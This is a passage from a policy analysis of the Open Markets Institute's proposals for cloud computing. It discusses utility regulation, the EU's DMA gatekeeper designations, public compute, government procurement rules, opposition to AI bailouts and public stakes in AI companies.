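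Nie and colleagues argue that computing is better suited to carrier duties than search or social media. Several US states have tried to classify social networks or Google's search engine as common carriers, but have faced legal challenges because these services tailor results to each user. Computing power, by contrast, is easy to measure and sell by the unit, and a provider "can, or should," offer it to everyone on uniform terms. The argument is convincing for storage and processing power, which providers already meter, but weaker for the hundreds of tools built on top of them, where customers are often paying for the differences between clouds.

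Nie and colleagues propose starting with the state commissions that already regulate electricity, which would enforce transparent prices, equal treatment and interoperability. These commissions know how to examine a monopoly's costs, and data centres are already among the largest customers of the power companies they oversee. But a data centre in Virginia can serve customers across the country, and a provider could face 50 different sets of rules or move work to the most lenient state. A federal regulator would suit the cloud better, although states might act sooner. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has successfully applied public utility law to a new industry in decades.

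### Capture and investment

A specialist regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. The risk is considerable in cloud computing, where a regulator would depend on three companies for information about their costs and would compete with them for engineers. The Institute prefers simple bans, which leave less room for lobbying. Its cost test, however, would require detailed judgements of the kind that companies can influence.

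Regulation could also protect the largest providers by burdening their challengers. Ramzanali's draft law sets no minimum size for the providers it covers, on the grounds that small businesses have little role in the market and newcomers should meet the same standards. A smaller provider would have to spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far fewer customers. The Institute's European proposals mostly avoid this problem by placing the main duties on dominant providers.

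AWS argued in June 2026 that additional EU rules could deter investment in Europe (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). This is a stronger objection to the cost test than to equal treatment, because investors might build less if a regulator could cut their returns after they had paid for a data centre. But if the regulator let providers recover all their costs plus a percentage, providers could earn more by spending more, which would encourage the overbuilding that the Institute also fears.

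### Europe's partial test

The EU may soon apply some of these duties through the Digital Markets Act (DMA), but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have made a final decision. Reports differ partly because some headlines present a preliminary finding as final. Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*, for example, describes only the preliminary finding that the Commission announced on 25 June 2026. In early October, Stan relayed a Bloomberg report that the final decision was still in draft and that the Commission planned to issue it in November, though it could be delayed.

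The DMA normally presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. AWS and Azure do not meet these thresholds, but the Commission can designate a service that falls below them after an investigation. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their entrenched customers, high switching costs and ability to keep much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems. If the Commission confirms the designations, the companies will have six months to comply. They could then face fines of up to 10% of worldwide sales for breaking the rules, or 20% for repeat offences.

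The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, argues that the Commission has confused size with control. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* (2026) accepts that the DMA lists cloud computing as a service it can cover, but says a gatekeeper must stand between businesses and their customers, as an app store does. According to ICLE, a business that runs its website on AWS is buying an input, much as it buys electricity. Without this distinction, ICLE argues, the Commission could treat any large supplier of something essential as a gatekeeper.

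This is a serious legal objection to using the DMA, but it does not refute the case for utility regulation. ICLE's examples of essential inputs include electricity and telecommunications, and governments regulate both. If ICLE is right, Europe may need a law written for infrastructure.

ICLE's economic evidence challenges the Institute more directly. It includes falling quality-adjusted prices, shifting market shares, customers that use several clouds and new competitors attracted by AI. But the very low switching rate in Britain suggests that many established customers are still stuck, even if new ones have more choice. In *Cloud Hidden, Rationale Unknown* (2026), ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, says there is no clear rationale for designation and accuses the EU of targeting American companies while sparing Europe's SAP and Spotify. But the EU has also applied the DMA to the Dutch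 company Booking and to TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance.

Critics and supporters both question why the Commission left out Google Cloud. ICLE says the Commission must explain why it included Microsoft, with about 21% of the world market, but not Google, with 14%. Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* (2026) calls for an investigation of Google, and in it von Thun warns that leaving Google out could give the company an unfair advantage. CISPE (2026), a trade association of European cloud providers, calls the omission a "structural flaw".

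Designation would not by itself create the utility that the Institute wants. In a submission before the investigations began, summarised in *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act*, the Institute said that two duties could apply to the cloud immediately: letting customers take their data elsewhere, and not using customers' commercial data to develop competing services. It said the rules on interoperability, fair access, bundling and self-preferencing needed changes. The DMA's explicit duty to offer FRAND access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, and its main ban on self-preferencing concerns rankings, so neither was written for companies that rent out chips.

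Some lawyers think the existing law can apply more broadly. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, finds a basis for "cloud neutrality" in the DMA's rules on switching between services. It would also apply the law's ban on bundling to the systems cloud customers use to manage logins and permissions.

In a separate investigation, the Commission is studying whether the current duties suit the cloud. In its April 2026 review, it concluded that it was too early to amend the DMA itself but that "targeted changes" to cloud duties might be needed, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). It could make these changes through a delegated act, which updates details of a law without reopening the whole text. Colville called such changes urgent in a September 2026 brief for the Institute.

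AWS and ICLE also object that the EU's Data Act already regulates switching between clouds. ICLE adds that Britain examined the same two companies and chose voluntary commitments. The Institute considers voluntary measures ineffective and says the Data Act's ban on egress fees applies only when a customer leaves a cloud completely. A company that moved its AI training to another provider but kept its website on AWS could therefore still have to pay egress fees.

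The two laws risk duplicating each other where both cover switching, and the Commission would need to say which rule applies. They overlap much less on equal treatment. The Data Act would not stop the provider in the invented example from charging a rival $3 and its own AI unit $2.

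## What role would public computing and public money play?

Alongside separation and utility rules, the third part of the Open Markets Institute's programme is public spending on cloud infrastructure. In its May 2025 report, the Institute says governments should pay for some computing capacity for users whom the market serves badly, and buy less from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It says the state should not try to replace private companies as the main provider of cloud infrastructure.

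### Public computers for researchers and start-ups

Public compute could store sensitive government data, or give researchers, non-profits and start-ups cheaper computing power. In its March 2025 submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, the Open Markets Institute described two ways to provide public compute. The government could supply it directly, as it does through the Department of Energy's supercomputers and the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme for researchers. Or it could fund a network of smaller facilities. The Institute does not say who would own the smaller facilities, or how applicants would be chosen under either system when demand exceeded supply.

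Small facilities would suit a university group adapting an open model, but not a group training a large model from scratch.

The Department of Energy's latest machines indicate the possible scale of public computing. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported plans for nine supercomputers at three national laboratories, paid for with public and private money. The largest AI machine, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. At $40,000 each, the top of Nvidia's price range, those chips would cost $4 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to spend $770 billion in 2026 on data centres and related equipment, or about $2.1 billion a day. Solstice's chips would cost less than the five companies spend in two days. Even if buildings, power and cooling doubled the cost, the total would be less than four days' spending.

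Whether Solstice is too small depends on what public compute is for. If a typical start-up needs 200 chips for a month, a machine of this size could serve 500 start-ups at once, though the laboratory housing Solstice will have its own research to run. Solstice could not force Amazon to lower its prices. In its March 2025 submission, the Institute says government must fund alternatives to undermine the large companies' power in the cloud. That would take far more capacity than Solstice has. The May report's aim of filling gaps in the market is more realistic.

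Public machines would also age quickly. In the Open Markets Institute's May 2026 report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Institute fellow Matthew Scherer writes that large technology companies replace AI chips every two to three years. A government that paid only for construction would soon own an outdated machine, and replacing Solstice's chips every three years would cost up to $1.3 billion a year. Many researchers could still use an outdated machine, but a start-up trying to compete with the leading models could not.

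Much of the money would also go to companies that already dominate the industry. Nvidia supplies Solstice's chips, and Oracle, the fourth-largest cloud provider, helped design the machine. Europe has the same problem with its "gigafactories", very large AI data centres that the EU plans to co-finance. *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) argues that even when European AI companies succeed, the value tends to flow to American AI developers and ultimately to the hyperscalers, and that subsidies for more capacity don't change the incentives behind this.

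This objection is strong if public compute is meant to reduce Nvidia's power. It matters less if the aim is to give a university access to chips, since the university would otherwise rent Nvidia's chips from someone else. The Institute is wary of building too much, which is one reason it wants providers to report their capacity. In the Institute's newsletter issue *Europe’s Tech Sovereignty Efforts*, Verdi (2026) still saw a case for more European capacity but wanted governments to define their needs before rushing to build.

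### Governments as customers

Purchasing could affect the market more, because governments already buy cloud services and would only have to change suppliers. Warso and Singh, who advocate European alternatives, say in *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* that European providers need customers and a level playing field, not subsidies. A long government contract would also give a small provider a predictable income that it could borrow against to build a new data centre.

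The Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act* submission sets out the institute's most detailed rules for government purchasing. Contracts would require strong cybersecurity, open standards and the ability to move data and software to another provider. They would also promote open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. Governments would reserve a "sizeable proportion" of contracts for non-dominant providers that met these conditions, particularly European ones.

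The Institute does not say what percentage of spending should be reserved. If, for example, a ministry spent €100 million a year on cloud services and reserved 30%, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not bid for €30 million of it. They could compete for the other €70 million if they accepted the same terms. The ministry would find it easier to leave any of its providers later, but it might pay more at first or give up some features.

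The Institute also wants a public marketplace where customers could compare providers' prices and terms for basic computing. The marketplace would cost much less than a supercomputer and could help private customers too.

It is hard to say how far purchasing rules would shift the market. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that public bodies were an important group of cloud customers but could not measure their share precisely (*Appendix K Public sector procurement*). The effect would also depend on which contracts a government reserved. A small provider might be able to store a city's archives but not replace every service that a defence ministry buys from Microsoft.

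In the United States, the Institute has focused on defence. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator Eric Schmitt reintroduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, a bill on how the military buys AI and cloud services. In the Institute's *Open Markets makes statement on reintroduction of Protecting AI and Cloud Competition*, Radsch praised two of the bill's provisions, one limiting how AI contractors can exploit government data and the other requiring reports on competition. The limits could stop a contractor from using military data to improve its commercial products, but neither provision would by itself move a contract from Amazon to a smaller company.

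In early June 2026 the European Commission proposed its Tech Sovereignty Package, which includes a Cloud and AI Development Act, a second law on chips and a strategy for open-source software. Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief*. The package would reserve some sensitive government cloud contracts for European companies. The Centre for European Reform's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026) describes the justification as preventing foreign spying and a "kill switch", a foreign government's ability to cut off a service.

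Verdi describes the reserved share as "a small portion", well short of what the Institute had requested. The two rules also exclude different companies, since Oracle could qualify under a rule against dominant providers but not under one favouring European providers.

In *Exit Strategy* (September 2026), Verdi, Colville and Wierzbicka called the package promising but not ambitious enough. They wanted stronger guarantees that it would not benefit the foreign companies that already dominate the market. For example, a European company could win a reserved contract and then run Microsoft's software on its own machines. The European Parliament and member governments can still change the proposals.

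ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* supports the focus on public purchasing but objects that the strictest security levels wrongly equate sovereignty with insulation from foreign law, owners and suppliers. It argues that Europe cannot realistically get that insulation for the cloud and AI services it most needs. An American export ban in June 2026 supports this argument, because it cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's most powerful models for several weeks and a European data centre would not have restored it. European ownership could still protect tax records and hospital files, which do not depend on an American model.

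### No bailouts

Scherer's report predicts that the AI boom will end in a crash and argues that taxpayers should not rescue the companies involved. OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure in November 2025, then withdrew the remark after a public outcry.

Scherer borrows a distinction between overt bailouts, such as loans and share purchases, and covert ones, such as tax relief or permission for a merger that competition law would normally forbid. He expects smaller cloud companies like CoreWeave to fail first in a crash, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google to ask to buy them. This would be a problem for the Institute's purchasing policy, because the small providers that governments had chosen in order to spread their risks could be among the first to collapse.

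Scherer proposes three responses to a crash. Governments should let failing companies go through bankruptcy and stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the smaller cloud companies cheaply. They should direct aid to workers, pensioners, electricity customers and others hurt by the crash. They should also tighten the rules on circular deals, debts hidden in shell companies and lightly regulated private lending.

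These proposals leave open who would take over the data centres if the richest buyers could not. Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes turning stranded data centres, which their owners can no longer run profitably, into a public cloud. Scherer recommends the paper for its fuller treatment of policy after a crash.

Whether this would be a bailout depends on the price. Suppose a company has borrowed $8 billion to build a data centre and goes bankrupt, and the highest private bid for the building and its chips is $3 billion. If the lenders have first claim on the proceeds and the company owns nothing else, the outcomes would be:

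| Price the government pays | Lenders recover | Shareholders recover | Public money above the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $3 billion | Nothing | None |
| $8 billion | $8 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |
| $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | $7 billion |

Only the first is consistent with Scherer's rule that investors should bear their own losses. His history of bailouts includes a precedent, the Penn Central railway. Congress refused to rescue it in 1970, let it go bankrupt and then passed laws to save its useful assets, which helped to create Amtrak, the publicly funded passenger railway. Data centres are a riskier purchase than track because their chips lose value quickly. The buildings and power connections last longer, so they may be a better purchase.

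### Shares in AI companies

Ramzanali's plan would have the public own machines, while other proposals would give it shares in AI companies. OpenAI has offered the US government 5% of its shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own 50% of the leading AI companies (R Street Institute, *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, 2026). President Trump has also favoured a partnership, telling reporters it "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). By November 2026 Washington held stakes in 40 companies across the economy (Klaassen, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, 2026).

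The Open Markets Institute opposes government stakes in AI companies. Its *Public Equity in AI?* (2026) calls them "fundamentally unworkable", and the Institute's *The Flaws in President Trump’s Industrial Strategy* (2025) had already described Trump's purchases of shares in other strategic companies as "geared to fail". Scherer warns that AI companies will present rescues as investments.

The Institute's argument for separation also applies to government ownership. A government that owned half of OpenAI would have a conflict of interest like a cloud company's, because a rule that cut OpenAI's profits would also cut the value of the public's shares.

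In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership. Shares would give the public part of the gains if AI became enormously profitable, while bankruptcy law and a public supercomputer would not. Taxes could raise money from those profits without making the government a part-owner of companies it regulates, although companies are experienced at avoiding taxes.

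### Can AI be unimportant if the cloud is essential?

Scherer argues that the AI industry is "neither strategically important nor vital to the U.S. economy". The Institute also says that modern life depends on the cloud, where AI makes up a large and growing share of the work. The two claims are compatible if AI is one of the cloud's many uses. A hospital needs its records whether or not people pay for chatbots. A bankrupt cloud company can also keep operating even if its shareholders lose their entire investment.

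Handling a cloud company's failure through ordinary bankruptcy would be harder than Scherer suggests. He says ordinary bankruptcy is enough for technology companies because, unlike banks, they do not hold the money people use to pay their bills. But cloud companies hold the data and run the systems that other businesses need to operate. A court would have to keep those systems running from the first day, so regulators would need to know in advance who would pay for staff and electricity.

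His claim about strategic importance is harder to reconcile with the Institute's other work. Its AI Action Plan submission calls AI "transformational", and Verdi treats Europe's loss of access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 as proof of dangerous dependence. If AI hardly mattered, that loss would have done Europe little harm, and there would be less reason to buy computing power for AI start-ups.

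Several of Scherer's premises are also out of date. He cited an estimate that the five largest spenders on AI infrastructure earned $25 billion from AI in 2025, and saw "no clear path" to profit for the industry. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, about 3 percent of revenue.

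Customers will clearly pay for AI, but some AI companies could still fail. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter was larger than its revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

Scherer also cites the "failure" of Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Amodei expected this too soon, and one AI developer does not represent every software company, but the missed deadline was poor evidence that the technology would disappoint. Scherer's broader claim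 that these systems break down on even moderately complex tasks is also out of date. METR, which tests AI models, found in November 2026 that the best public ones could complete half of a set of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

The case against bailouts does not depend on these premises. If AI is valuable, other investors will have reason to buy a failed company's models and machines, so taxpayers need not protect the first owners. The case for public compute is stronger if Scherer is wrong about AI, because researchers and small companies would then lose more by being unable to afford it.
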